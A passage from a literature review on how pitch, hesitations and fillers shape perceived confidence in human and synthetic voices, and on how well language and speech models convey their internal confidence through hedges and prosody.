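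Van Zant and Berger measured perceived confidence but did not control it separately, so another quality of the persuasive readings, such as liveliness, could account for some of the effect. Their explanation also fits reviews better than factual answers. Listeners can learn how much a reviewer likes a product from how convinced the reviewer sounds, but the day of a dental appointment does not depend on how strongly anyone feels about it.

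Guyer and colleagues argue that the effect of a confident voice depends on how much listeners think about the message. In one experiment, some listeners had to remember an eight-digit number and believed the researchers might discard their answers, while others could concentrate and had more reason to. A lower-pitched voice sounded more confident to both groups. It influenced the distracted listeners' attitudes directly, without making their thoughts about the message more favourable. It made the attentive listeners' thoughts more favourable, which in turn influenced their attitudes.

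A more confident voice did not always persuade, though. In another experiment, attentive listeners heard about a course in either public speaking or photography. Combining a lower pitch with faster speech made the speaker sound confident for both courses, but it improved opinions only of the public speaking course, where the speaker's delivery was a reason to think the course might work. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment with Spanish speakers.

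These two experiments are difficult to reconcile, because an irrelevant tone swayed attentive listeners in one but not in the other. Guyer and colleagues suggest that a voice is more likely to bias people's thoughts when the information is ambiguous, which may explain the difference. Their theory also allows a confident voice to reduce persuasion, for example by making people think less carefully about strong arguments. Elsewhere they suggest that the same voice could make people examine the arguments more closely. Because the theory allows both effects, it can explain many results but does not predict very precisely what a user will do.

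None of these persuasion experiments shows over-trust. They measure impressions and attitudes, such as how much listeners like a product, and mostly don't test anything listeners could get wrong, such as a date.

### Rising pitch and the speaker's gender

The same rise can also have a different effect in a woman's voice. Roche, Asaro and colleagues (2023), in *Gender stereotypes and social perception of vocal confidence*, describe earlier work in which both women and men used rises when they lacked confidence. Listeners rated the women as less confident, especially when the women used a rise. The women might have produced their rises differently from the men, so the researchers used a computer to make a fairer comparison.

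The researchers recorded four women saying "yeah" and "no" and gave each word a falling, rising or flat pitch. They then lowered copies of the recordings by 19%, or nearly 4 semitones, to make voices that most listeners took for men's. American students heard the words as answers to questions such as "Is a leopard a cat?" and rated the speaker's confidence from 0 to 100. Some students heard one female voice and its lowered copy, while others heard all eight voices.

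Rising pitch lowered confidence ratings in every group, by around 40 points for some combinations of voice and word. The question being answered had no significant effect on the ratings, although one of the three was "Are cats and dogs the same animal?" Listeners could evidently rate a "yeah" as confident without considering whether it was true.

Among students who heard one female voice and its copy, the female version sounded less confident only when it said "no" with a rise. The two versions did not differ reliably on "yeah" or on either word with a fall. Among students who heard all eight voices in a mixed order, the difference on the rising "no" disappeared, and the female voices were rated as more confident on "yeah". Roche and colleagues suggest that people rely on a stereotype when they have little information, but abandon it after hearing many voices of both kinds use the same rise.

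That is plausible, but the researchers analysed the groups separately and did not directly test whether the gender difference varied between them. Students in the larger conditions also rated 96 answers instead of 24, so they had more practice. About 86% of the students were women, and in Jiang's research women distinguished confident from unconfident voices more sharply than men did. Lowering the pitch also does not reproduce everything that makes a voice sound male, such as the resonances of a longer vocal tract.

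A person who uses one assistant hears the same voice every day, which is closer to the condition where the gender difference appeared. If that voice is female and says "no" with a rise, users may hear more doubt in it than in a lower-pitched version with the same contour. But users would also have far more time to get used to the voice than the students in Roche and colleagues' study had, and 24 short answers can't show whether the difference would last.

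## Synthetic voices made to sound sure or unsure

Actors asked to say "uh" at a set point in a sentence often sound forced, which limits what experimenters can learn from the recordings. With a synthesiser, researchers can insert the "uh", stretch a word or raise the last syllable without changing the rest of the sentence. They can also test whether people hear doubt in a machine's voice at all, since a pause before an answer may only mean that the computer is slow.

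### A rise, a delay and a "hmmm"

Wollermann and Lasarcyk (2007), in *Modeling and Perceiving of (Un)Certainty in Articulatory Speech Synthesis*, used a synthesiser that calculates sound from a three-dimensional model of the vocal tract. German students listened to calls in which an automated weather service answered a question about next week's weather in two words, such as "eher kalt" ("rather cold"). In the first experiment, 38 students rated how certain the answers sounded, from 1 to 5. The median was 4 when the answer came after one second and ended with falling pitch, and 3 when it came after 2.2 seconds and ended with rising pitch.

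That comparison changed the timing and the pitch together. Wollermann and Lasarcyk therefore played answers with different combinations of cues to 34 other students.

| Version of the answer | Median certainty rating |
|---|---|
| Fall, after 1 second | 4 |
| Rise, after 1 second | 3 to 3.5 |
| Rise, after 2.2 seconds | 3 |
| Rise, after a "hmmm" with silence on both sides | 2 |

With the delay held at one second, replacing the fall with a rise lowered the median by half a point to a point, so pitch alone can make a machine sound unsure. Lengthening the delay added no significant doubt, although in the Dutch quiz delays indicated how sure speakers felt better than rises did. Wollermann and Lasarcyk suggest that listeners expect a machine to need some time. If so, a voice assistant can't rely on silence to express doubt, because a slow connection produces the same silence.

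The "hmmm" lowered the median by another point, but that version also contained 2.5 seconds of silence, and no version combined a "hmmm" with a fall. The experiment therefore does not show the effect of the sound alone. The wording may have mattered too, since "rather cold" is vague in any tone of voice.

In *On the role of disfluent speech for uncertainty in articulatory speech synthesis*, Bellinghausen, Fangmeier and colleagues (2019) tested three cues of uncertainty, separately and together: a delay, an "äh" and rising pitch. Their 36 listeners heard a robot name the fruit or vegetable in a picture with a single German word, such as "Bananen". The robot answered after one second or four, with or without an "äh". From the stressed syllable to the last one, its pitch fell by 8 semitones, rose by 1 or rose by 7. Each cue alone made the robot sound less certain than an answer after one second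 with falling pitch and no "äh", and all three together made it sound less certain than any single cue. The researchers report that their group's earlier study of 261 students also found that the cues add up.

The size of the rise made no significant difference to how doubtful the voice sounded, though, even between 1 semitone and 7. If a higher ending conveyed more doubt, the larger rise should have stood out. Perhaps listeners only registered that the pitch had not fallen. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, since each student rated just nine of the test answers and the researchers set a strict significance threshold to allow for 30 comparisons.

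Adding another cue did not always make an answer sound more doubtful. An "äh" did when the answer already had a long pause and a rise, but adding the large rise to an answer with a long pause and an "äh" made no significant difference.

Such cues also work for listeners who are not students. Bellinghausen (2024), in *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults*, varied pauses, intonation and hesitation in speech played to 28 autistic and 28 non-autistic adults, and both groups reliably heard different levels of uncertainty.

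### How much of the doubt comes from pitch

Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues, in *Where's the uh, hesitation?* (2022), compared pitch with speed and fillers in whole sentences. They trained a synthesiser on an Irish man's unscripted monologues so that its "uh" would sound natural. They made 27 versions of each of eight sentences, such as "I think that's the more accurate version." The versions combined three average pitches, three speeds, and an "uh" at the start, in the middle or not at all. Thirty-five people rated all 216 clips on a slider from "very hesitant" to "very confident", and the analysis includes 34 of these raters.

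The voice sounded surest when it was low, fast and free of fillers, and least sure when it was high and slow with an "uh" in the middle. The researchers report the strength of each cue as an F statistic, which compares the differences the cue makes with the variation it leaves unexplained. F was 598 for the filler, 99 for average pitch and 52 for speed.

These figures depend on how much the researchers changed each cue, and they are not shares of the total effect. Average pitch went from 107 Hz in the low versions to 147 Hz in the high ones, or about 5.5 semitones, which is easy to hear. The fast versions were only 19% faster than the slow ones. A bigger change in speed might well have had a larger effect than pitch.

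The figure for average pitch may also include some effect of the final contour. Kirkland and colleagues set a target for the average, and the synthesiser met it with whatever contour fitted the original speaker's habits. Only some clips ended in a rise, which can raise the average. The results agree with earlier findings that a low voice sounds confident, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a low voice from that of a low ending.

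The position of the filler also mattered. Listeners heard more doubt in "the more uh, accurate version" than in "Uh, I think that's the more accurate version". An opening "uh" may suggest only that the speaker is getting started, while one in the middle suggests trouble with the next word. In "It's on, uh, Tuesday", for example, the speaker sounds unsure of the day.

Kirkland and colleagues recommend that developers use fillers for large changes in perceived certainty, and use pitch and speed for fine adjustments. But in their results, the difference between low and medium pitch was significant only in sentences without an "uh", so pitch allows less fine adjustment when a filler is present. The large rise that made no significant difference after a pause and an "äh" fits this pattern.

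Elmers, O'Mahony and Székely (2023), in *Synthesis after a couple PINTs*, trained a voice on university lectures and had it produce pauses containing fillers, breaths, silences and tongue clicks. Fifty British listeners rated how certain it sounded from 1 to 7. Speech without any of these features sounded most certain. Speech with a combination of them scored lowest, but not significantly lower than speech with fillers, which suggests that fillers caused most of the drop in perceived certainty.

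Loudness and timing can also affect each other. In *Synthesising Uncertainty*, Székely, Mendelson and Gustafson (2017) varied vocal effort, which is roughly how hard a speaker pushes the voice. Lower effort, fillers and stretched function words, as in "theee answer", all made the voice sound less certain. These effects did not simply add up, particularly when stretched words were combined with fillers or low effort. An engineer who had measured each cue separately could therefore misjudge how uncertain a combination would sound.

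The experiments don't give a percentage for pitch, but they suggest that the kind of pitch change matters. Average pitch had a much weaker effect than fillers in Kirkland and colleagues' sentences. A final rise can have about as much effect as a filler, at least in very short answers, where Bellinghausen and colleagues found no significant difference between an "äh" alone and a rise of 7 semitones alone. In a longer answer, a listener may hear several hesitations before the final contour.

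### Doubt about the weather or about the speaker

A forecaster can be sure that the chance of frost is 40%, even though the frost itself is uncertain. Most experiments ask listeners only how sure the speaker sounds. In *From Delays to Densities*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) investigated whether vocal signs of doubt also change how people understand uncertain data.

Twenty people, and then 40 others, ranked versions of a forecast from "concrete" to "fuzzy". Among the spoken versions, a question-like contour was the clearest sign of fuzziness, followed by delays and then by average pitch. In the first group, 55% did not rank a voice differently when its pitch changed by 10%, or about 1.7 semitones. This supports the view that pitch contour matters more than average pitch.

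The main experiments used spoken forecasts of the night's lowest temperature. The doubtful version included hedges such as "might be around". The voice paused for 0.2 seconds before each number, said the number at 65% of normal speed and lowered its pitch by 5%. In the first experiment, 109 participants received the forecasts as speech, text or charts. In the second, 128 people heard one of five spoken versions, and the most doubtful one added a question contour.

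Adding signs of doubt to the voice had no measurable effect on people's trust in the forecast, their confidence in their own decisions or the decisions themselves. One reason may be that the forecasts already stated the uncertainty in numbers, such as a 50% chance that the temperature would fall within a given range, so listeners had little need to infer it from the tone.

The changes to the voice may also have suggested something other than doubt. People slow down when they read out a phone number so that the listener can catch it. Stokes and colleagues lowered the pitch to keep the numbers from sounding emphatic, but a lower voice usually sounds surer. The pitch change was less than a semitone, so it probably had little effect either way.

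The experiments don't show whether listeners thought the data or the speaker was uncertain. "Fuzzy" could describe either, and nobody rated how sure the speaker sounded. To separate the two, researchers could ask listeners for the chance of frost and then ask how confident the speaker sounded in that figure. The distinction matters for any assistant that states probabilities. If it says "There's a 70% chance of rain" in a hesitant voice, the user could conclude that the chance of rain is below 70%, or that the assistant isn't sure 70% is right.

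### Cloned voices

Voice cloning copies a person's voice from recordings. In *Voice-Cloning Artificial-Intelligence Speakers Can Also Mimic Human-Specific Vocal Expression*, Chen and Jiang (2023) examined whether a clone can also reproduce a confident or doubtful tone. Ten Mandarin speakers said 30 statements in confident, doubtful and neutral tones. The researchers cloned the voices from these recordings with Huawei's voice assistant, Xiaoyi, and compared 2,700 human and cloned clips.

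The speakers raised their pitch to sound confident and lowered it to sound doubtful, and the clones showed a similar pattern. Programs trained to recognise the three tones in one source, such as the human recordings, also did better than chance on the other sources. But Chen and Jiang made separate clones for each tone, so the software did not select which statements to voice with doubt.

Higher pitch went with confidence in these recordings, whereas the Irish voice in Kirkland and colleagues' experiment sounded more confident at a lower pitch. The difference may come from the language or from the speakers' acting. Either way, a developer can't assume that a pitch setting that sounds confident in English will sound confident in Mandarin.

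Chen, Pell and Jiang (2025), in *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?*, tested how people respond to such clones. Forty native Chinese speakers heard 320 confident and doubtful statements, half of them spoken by clones, and rated each on 16 seven-point scales. The clones sounded 0.45 standard deviations less confident and 0.60 less trustworthy than the people they copied.

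When a listener's confidence rating was one standard deviation higher, the trust rating was about 1.05 points higher for cloned voices and 0.97 points higher for human ones, so listeners did not seem to discount confidence in an artificial voice. However, the same listener gave both ratings to the same clip, and someone who liked a voice may have scored it highly on each. The figures also don't show how trust varied with the tone the researchers intended.

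Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people treat AI voices as an out-group, much as they may treat speakers with a foreign accent. When the researchers combined the scales into broader measures, greater expressiveness went with greater appeal in human voices but not in clones. Their measure of expressiveness mixes confidence with speed, loudness and squeakiness, so the result does not show that listeners ignored confidence in particular.

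The researchers do not report telling listeners which voices were artificial. Many listeners could probably hear it, since the clones scored 1.36 standard deviations lower on humanlikeness. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people's preference for human voices weakened when they knew the source was artificial, but that preference is different from a response to a confident tone. A direct test would be to play the same confident and doubtful clips to two groups and tell only one that the speaker was an AI.

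If an assistant's tone varied from answer to answer, users might also wonder whether they were still hearing the same speaker. *Prosodic cues strengthen human-AI voice boundaries* (2025), by the same three researchers, reports a test in which 80 listeners judged whether two clips came from one speaker. When both clips came from people, or both from clones, listeners were right nearly every time. Accuracy dropped by about 7% when one clip sounded confident and the other doubtful, so most listeners would probably still recognise the assistant.

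### Why "um" can help

Hesitation makes a machine sound less sure, but users may still prefer one that hesitates. In *Calling um… John or Calling John!* (2012), Aharonson, Aharonson and colleagues proposed tying a voice dialler's hesitation to its recognition confidence, which is the software's estimate of how likely it is to have recognised the name correctly. They tested a simulated Hebrew dialler on 22 people, who imagined they were driving and said the names of people to call.

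The dialler had three versions. One said "Dialing Haim Cohen" straight away, another stretched the Hebrew word for "to" and paused before the name, and the third did the same but added an "um". The dialler got 8 of 20 names wrong. Each participant tried two of the versions and rated them from 1 to 7.

| Version of the dialler | Satisfaction | Credibility | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sounded sure | 4.42 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
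| Hesitated more when less confident | 4.75 | 4.83 | 3.42 |
| Hesitated more when more confident | 4.46 | 4.54 | 4.21 |

The dialler whose hesitation matched its confidence did best on every measure. Users said the hesitation prepared them for mistakes, and one took it as a hint to pronounce the name better next time. But even the reversed dialler, which hesitated over names it had got right, seemed more credible than the one that always sounded sure. Its advantage in credibility was about two-thirds as large as the matched dialler's, so much of the matched dialler's advantage may come from sounding human rather than from giving useful warnings. However, users were most frustrated with the reversed dialler.

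The experiment had 22 participants and no significance tests, so it can only suggest these patterns. The researchers call their results preliminary. Hesitation also lengthened the response from 1.5 seconds to about 4, which gave users more time to stop a wrong call.

In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) measured how competent people thought a speech agent was before and after they used it. They recruited 61 Irish participants and analysed data from 56. Each participant took turns with the agent to describe and select pictures on a grid. Some pictures were visible only to the participant and others only to the agent. The agent spoke fluently to 30 participants and began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" for the other 26.

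After the game, people rated the hesitant agent, which said "um", as more competent and dependable than the fluent one. Participants had also filled in the same questionnaire before they heard the agent, based on what they expected of speech agents in general. Ratings after the game were significantly lower than these first ratings in the fluent group and almost the same in the hesitant group. The difference therefore arose because the fluent agent fell short of expectations, while the hesitant one only met them.

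Jacka and colleagues suggest that hesitation suited a game in which neither player could see everything. A fluent agent may have seemed unaware of the difficulty. They did not interview participants afterwards, so this explanation is a guess. Their questionnaire measured how competent the agent seemed as a conversation partner, which is different from knowing the right answers.

Hesitation can lower listeners' opinion of a speaker who is supposed to be an expert. Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely, in *Pardon my disfluency* (2023), had 20 people rate synthetic speakers who gave short lectures or explained outdoor skills. The speakers repeated some words, as in "we'll we'll discuss", and in some clips said "um" between the repeated words. The "um" made them sound less confident and people less willing to learn from them, but it did not significantly lower ratings of their general competence.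 Repetitions did lower those ratings, especially repetitions that are unusual in ordinary speech. Neither affected how friendly the speakers sounded.

The findings on sincerity are hard to interpret. According to the results section, speakers with more of the common repetitions seemed more sincere, but according to the discussion, more repetition made speakers seem less sincere.

In a second experiment, half of the 32 listeners heard the speaker apologise for being nervous, which gave them a reason for the hesitation. The other half heard the same lectures without the apology. These clips contained repetitions but no "um". Without the apology, listeners rated the speaker's competence at an average of 5.69 out of 7 for fluent speech and 3.38 for speech with eight repetitions, including unusual ones. With the apology, the averages were 5.13 and 4.81. Listeners apparently blamed the repetitions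 on nerves, even though the voice was synthetic.

This helps explain how an "um" can lower perceived confidence without lowering perceived competence. The "um" is a sign of doubt about one answer, while listeners judge the speaker's competence partly by why they think the speaker hesitated. Suppose the user's calendar contains two dentist's appointments, one on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the assistant says "Um, Tuesday". A user who knows about both may be glad that the assistant noticed the clash. If there is only one appointment, the same "um" suggests that the assistant has trouble reading the calendar.

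If a user looks away in the middle of an answer, a synthetic voice can also pause or stretch a word to give them time to catch up, rather than to signal doubt. These hesitations can improve task performance, although listeners tend to rate the sound quality of hesitant synthetic speech lower.

*How to train your fillers* (Székely, Henter and colleagues, 2019) explains that a voice trained on spontaneous speech can insert "uh" and "um" into a fluent text without being told to, if nobody has labelled the fillers in its training data. An assistant with such a voice might say "It's on, uh, Tuesday" when the date is certain and "It's on Tuesday" when it is a guess. Users who treat hesitation as a warning would then check the date that was certain and accept the guess.

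## Measurements of models: what they know, say and sound like

An assistant needs an internal signal that separates guesses from known facts if it is to hesitate only when guessing. Language models contain such information but express it unreliably in words. A synthesiser that receives only the words repeats these errors in expressed confidence.

### Scoring words against confidence

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy. Faithfulness compares the certainty of the words with the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers give each sentence a decisiveness between 0 and 1, which is how certain it sounds to a reader, and estimate the model's confidence in it on the same scale. The faithfulness score is one minus the average gap:

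faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) · Σ |decisiveness_i − confidence_i|

Here n is the number of sentences. Suppose an assistant gives a three-sentence reply about an appointment.

| Sentence | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's on Tuesday." | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "It's probably at ten." | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| "You might need your insurance card." | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The average gap is 0.2, so the score is a respectable 0.8, even though the gap is largest in the sentence the user most needs. The score also doesn't depend on whether the answers are true, so the model working from last month's calendar gets a perfect 1 if it states its wrong answer without hedging. A model that is 95% confident in nearly everything can score about 0.95 without ever hedging, so a useful test needs plenty of questions that the model is unsure about.

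### What a model's "probably" is worth

Decisiveness scores rest on the assumption that a model uses hedges as people do. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) drops this assumption. If a model used "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 90%, the word would mislead someone unfamiliar with the model, but an engineer who knew the pattern could correct for it.

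The researchers tested 13 models on 11 datasets and told each model to answer briefly, with at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more replies to the same question and had another model count how many contradicted the sentence. If 4 replies out of 20 contradicted "It's probably in Vienna", the confidence would be 80%. They then averaged the confidence across all sentences with the same hedge.

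Within one dataset, this average was a fair guide to individual sentences, with typical errors of 8 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the average to a different dataset, the errors grew to between 12 and 29 points, with GPT-5's rising from 11 to 26. The confidence behind a hedge also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, though for Gemini 3.1 Pro the link was very weak. The same "probably" can therefore reflect higher confidence on an easy subject than on a hard one.

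Different hedges also corresponded to fairly similar levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan divided the standard deviation of the hedges' average confidence levels within a dataset by their mean and got values from 0.08 to 0.29. For a model whose hedges average 80% confidence, that is a standard deviation of about 6 to 23 percentage points.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently from one dataset to the next, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the expressions. Without it, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The most dependable information in these models' wording is therefore whether they hedged at all. An engineer who gave "possibly" a more doubtful tone than "probably" would be relying on a distinction that most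 of the models don't make consistently.

People and models also use the same word for different probabilities. For *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), Duan, Liu and colleagues collected human ratings of 115 expressions from earlier research, averaging 336 per expression. Models often used "possible" with much less uncertainty than people attach to it, so a user would overestimate the model's uncertainty. The researchers propose using a model's right and wrong answers to learn what probability each of its expressions should carry.

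### Hedges, numbers and repeated answers

Telling a model to hedge makes its hedges more informative. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small program on human judgements to turn a hedged sentence into a confidence score, then compared several ways of measuring a model's confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error for GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions, where lower is better.

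| Source of the confidence | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges, with no special instruction | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Hedges, when told to hedge if unsure | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| A number stated by the model | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Repeated answers gave the best calibration on all three sets. The instruction to hedge also helped on all three, but it left a large error on SimpleQA, where the model gets only about one question in five right.

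Stated numbers did badly on NQ-Open by this measure, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better than hedges did. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated number about 74% of the time, compared with 60% for hedges, even with the instruction. A developer deciding which answers to flag might therefore prefer the numbers, and could rescale them afterwards.

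Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, ran a similar comparison in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, hedges and then stated numbers. Tao and colleagues found that numbers were better calibrated than hedges on SimpleQA, so the order of those two depends on the questions. In both studies, models' internal confidence was better calibrated than the confidence they expressed in words.

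Confidence is unusually easy to measure when the answer is a letter, though. If the model has to choose among A, B, C and D, its confidence can be read from a single step. A spoken reply has no such step, because the model can word the same answer in several ways. It might say "Tuesday", "the fourteenth" or "the day after tomorrow", and the probability of each wording is not the probability that the appointment is on that day. For speech, it is more practical to ask the question several times and compare the answers, although this is slow and expensive.

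Calibration was better in English than in the other six languages. Native speakers also differed in how they read hedges. Seven to ten people per language read 80 answers with hedges of varying strength and gave a percentage range for how confident the AI seemed in each answer. Italian and Hindi speakers attributed more confidence to the weakest expressions than most of the others did, and Japanese speakers attributed less to the strongest. Even within one language the ranges were wide, averaging 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. The differences between languages are uncertain because each group was so small, but the wide ranges are a problem for any score that assigns "probably" a single number.

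### More confidence in its own answers

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. They placed each of the four options in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked six open-weight models how confident they were that the answer was correct.

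The models' confidence was higher when the answer appeared in their own turn. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". It was 16 when the researchers directly read the probability that the model would label the answer true. Across individual models, the difference ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama model's percentages to 46 for the larger Qwen model's phrases.

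The researchers tried all four options, so the models had not chosen the answers, and three quarters of the answers were wrong. The extra confidence came from where the answer appeared in the conversation, and most of it was in wrong answers. The researchers suggest moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking the model how sure it is, which reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

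The same paper traces most of the problem to an earlier stage, when the model is trained to follow instructions. This training raised calibration error by an average of 13 points on these questions, and the chat format added nearly 3 more. People who talk to an assistant are normally using a model with this training in the chat format.

The bias could matter for designs like GPT‑Live's, where the voice model speaks an answer that another model worked out. If the answer appears in the voice model's own turn, the voice model may treat it as more certain than the other model did. This is a guess, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested text models and asked them directly about their confidence.

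### How a speech model sets the pitch

Whatever confidence a model has, a single-model system still has to turn it into pitch and timing. ProsodyLM makes the process unusually easy to follow. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PROSODYLM*, describe how it generates a sentence as text first and then goes through the words again, choosing a pause and five values for each:

- the average length of its speech sounds
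- the range of its pitch, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- its median pitch
- the slope of the straight line that best fits its pitch
- its loudness

Each value is one of 512 steps, and the model predicts it the same way it predicts the next word. A decoder then fills in the fine detail and produces the sound. For "It's on Tuesday", a plain fall in pitch would appear as a negative slope on "Tuesday" and a rise as a positive one.

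This scheme does not represent a fall-rise well. Suppose the pitch on "Tuesday" drops by 4 semitones and climbs back at the same rate. The best straight line through it is flat. The line is also flat for a pitch that climbs by 4 semitones and drops back within the same band, and the range and median are the same too. Because the five values are identical for both contours, they don't determine which one the decoder should produce. In a longer phrase, the drop and the climb may fall on different words, which removes the problem.

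ProsodyLM was trained on about 30,000 hours of audiobooks. One test gave the model a line of dialogue followed by "he said in a high voice" or "he said in a low voice", and measured the difference in average pitch between the two versions. The difference was much larger for ProsodyLM than for similar models with other kinds of speech token, but GPT-4o's was about six times ProsodyLM's. When the models had to infer the style, GPT-4o's difference was only about 1.4 times ProsodyLM's. Models can evidently take a tone from the text, and GPT-4o did so most strongly when the text named the tone.

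Audiobooks, however, are poor training data for how people sound when they are guessing, because the narrator is reading from a script and only acting out the characters' doubts. A model trained on these recordings can learn to say "I'm not sure" hesitantly, but it can't learn from them to sound hesitant when it gives an answer to which it assigns a 60% probability.

### From hidden states to the voice

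A model may also contain information about the right tone that its voice doesn't express. *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between understanding and delivery. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise the emotion of a reply from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each word. The classifier was right 41% of the time, compared with 18% when it had only the codes for the words. Yet models of this kind often speak in a flat voice.

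Their system, SASLM, gives this information a separate route to the voice:

1. The language model computes a hidden state for each word of its reply.
2. A narrow layer compresses the hidden state. Training penalises it for keeping too much, which discourages it from storing which word it is and leaves mostly how to say it.
3. The compressed version adjusts the word's code before the speech part of the model turns it into sound.
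4. In the last stage of training, the model produces several spoken versions of a reply and scores them for emotion, prosody and naturalness. It then learns to favor the better ones.

The classifier recognised the emotion from the compressed version 65% of the time. The pitch variance of SASLM's voice was 63.4, compared with 49.8 for Qwen3-Omni, a model ten times its size. The emotion of the voice matched that of the text in 36% of SASLM's replies and 25% of Qwen3-Omni's. An AI judge found a much smaller gap in overall quality, rating SASLM 4.33 out of 5 and Qwen3-Omni 4.25.

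Wang and colleagues call SASLM self-aware, but it matches the voice to emotion, and they did not measure confidence. A livelier voice could even make the model sound less certain, since Goupil and colleagues' listeners heard steadier pitch as surer. Tao and colleagues mention probes that estimate a model's uncertainty from its hidden states, so the compressed signal could in principle carry confidence to the pitch without any hedge in the wording. Training would have to reward that, though, and SASLM's training rewards a fitting emotion.

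### Tone on request

A developer could try asking a model for a suitable tone if it cannot set one by itself. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well voice models follow such requests, using 1,001 spoken prompts in English and Chinese. It covers confident, hesitant and doubting tones, along with many unrelated features such as whispering or sounding elderly. Some prompts ask the model to read a sentence in one tone, and others ask it to change tone partway through. A third group makes no explicit request, and the model has to respond suitably to the way the user is speaking.

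The table shows the English results. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compared each model's recording with Gemini Audio's and chose the better one. A score of 50 therefore means the model was roughly as good as Gemini Audio, not that it got half the requests right.

| Model | One tone | Change of tone | Fitting the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Audio | 66.5 | 61.1 | 52.4 |
| GPT Audio | 46.4 | 52.9 | 57.7 |
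| Doubao Realtime Voice | 28.1 | 22.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 12.5 | 7.9 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Realtime | 6.8 | 5.0 | 48.6 |

In Chinese, Doubao came first overall and Gemini Audio third, so a model's control of tone in one language is a poor predictor of its control in another. The judge and the top model in English both come from Google, which might have biased the results, but human judges ranked the models in the same order in English.

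Liu and colleagues report the judge's direct ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, because scores relative to a rival can't show which task is hardest. The models averaged 66 for holding one tone and 57 for changing it. An assistant that matched its voice to its confidence would need to make such changes all the time. In "It's on Tuesday, at ten, I think", for example, the day may be certain and the time a guess, so the first half should sound firm and the second doubtful. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

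A request can also change more than the developer intended. In *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?*, Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) asked 22 synthetic voices to read the same 105-word passage ten times "politely and formally" and ten times "casually and informally". People tend to slow down when they are polite, and the researchers tested whether the voices had learned to do the same without being told.

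All 11 Google voices and 8 of the 11 OpenAI voices spoke significantly more slowly in the polite readings than in the casual ones. The other three were also slower on average, but not significantly. The polite readings took about 26% longer for Google's voices and 8% longer for OpenAI's. One Google voice, Charon, went from 33 seconds in the casual reading to 48 in the polite one. The instruction included formality as well as politeness, so either could have caused the slowing.

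The voices had therefore learned a link between a social style and a speaking speed without explicit instruction. A link between doubt and tone could arise in the same way, at least when the prompt asks for doubt. But Kirkland and colleagues' listeners heard slower speech as less confident, so a company that prompts its assistant to be polite may also make it sound slightly less sure of everything, including what it reliably gets right.

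### What models pick up from the user's voice

Users also express doubt through pitch. A user who says "It's on Tuesday?" with a rise may want confirmation, but a model that attends only to the words will take it as a statement. Liu and colleagues examined 67 unsuitable replies by Gemini Audio and found that the model had overlooked the user's tone in 43% of them. For example, when a user sarcastically said that someone's work was truly "perfect", the model replied that it was glad the user liked it.

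Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, tested whether audio models follow text or sound when the two disagree. They gave six open models a recording and a written claim about it, for example that the speaker was angry when the voice was happy, or that the speaker was a man when the voice was a woman's. They warned the models in the prompt that the claim might not match the recording. The models followed the text 78% of the time, averaged across models and types of conflict.

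The sound may still have reached the language model. In Qwen2-Audio, one of the models tested, a simple classifier identified the speaker's gender perfectly from the signal that reached the language model. Yet when the model described the speaker in its own words, it repeated the false claim every time. When Banerjee and colleagues stopped the words it was generating from drawing on the claim in the network's middle layers, the share of false descriptions fell to 43% for gender and 38% for emotion. However, gender is easy to hear, so the perfect score does not show that a cue as slight as a final rise survives equally well.

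The models did worst on sarcasm, scoring between 13.5% and 21.1% when given only the recording. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the sound alone often didn't determine the right label, so they left sarcasm out of their analysis of the mechanism. Rockwell found that people also struggle to recognise spontaneous sarcasm from sound alone. Without human scores on the same recordings, nobody can tell how much of the models' failure is due to the difficulty of the task.

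The written claims also make this conflict unusual, since few users state their mood in text. A test closer to how people use an assistant would give it the same sentence spoken with falling pitch and with rising pitch, and check whether its reply changes.

### ChatGPT's voice in 2025 and 2026

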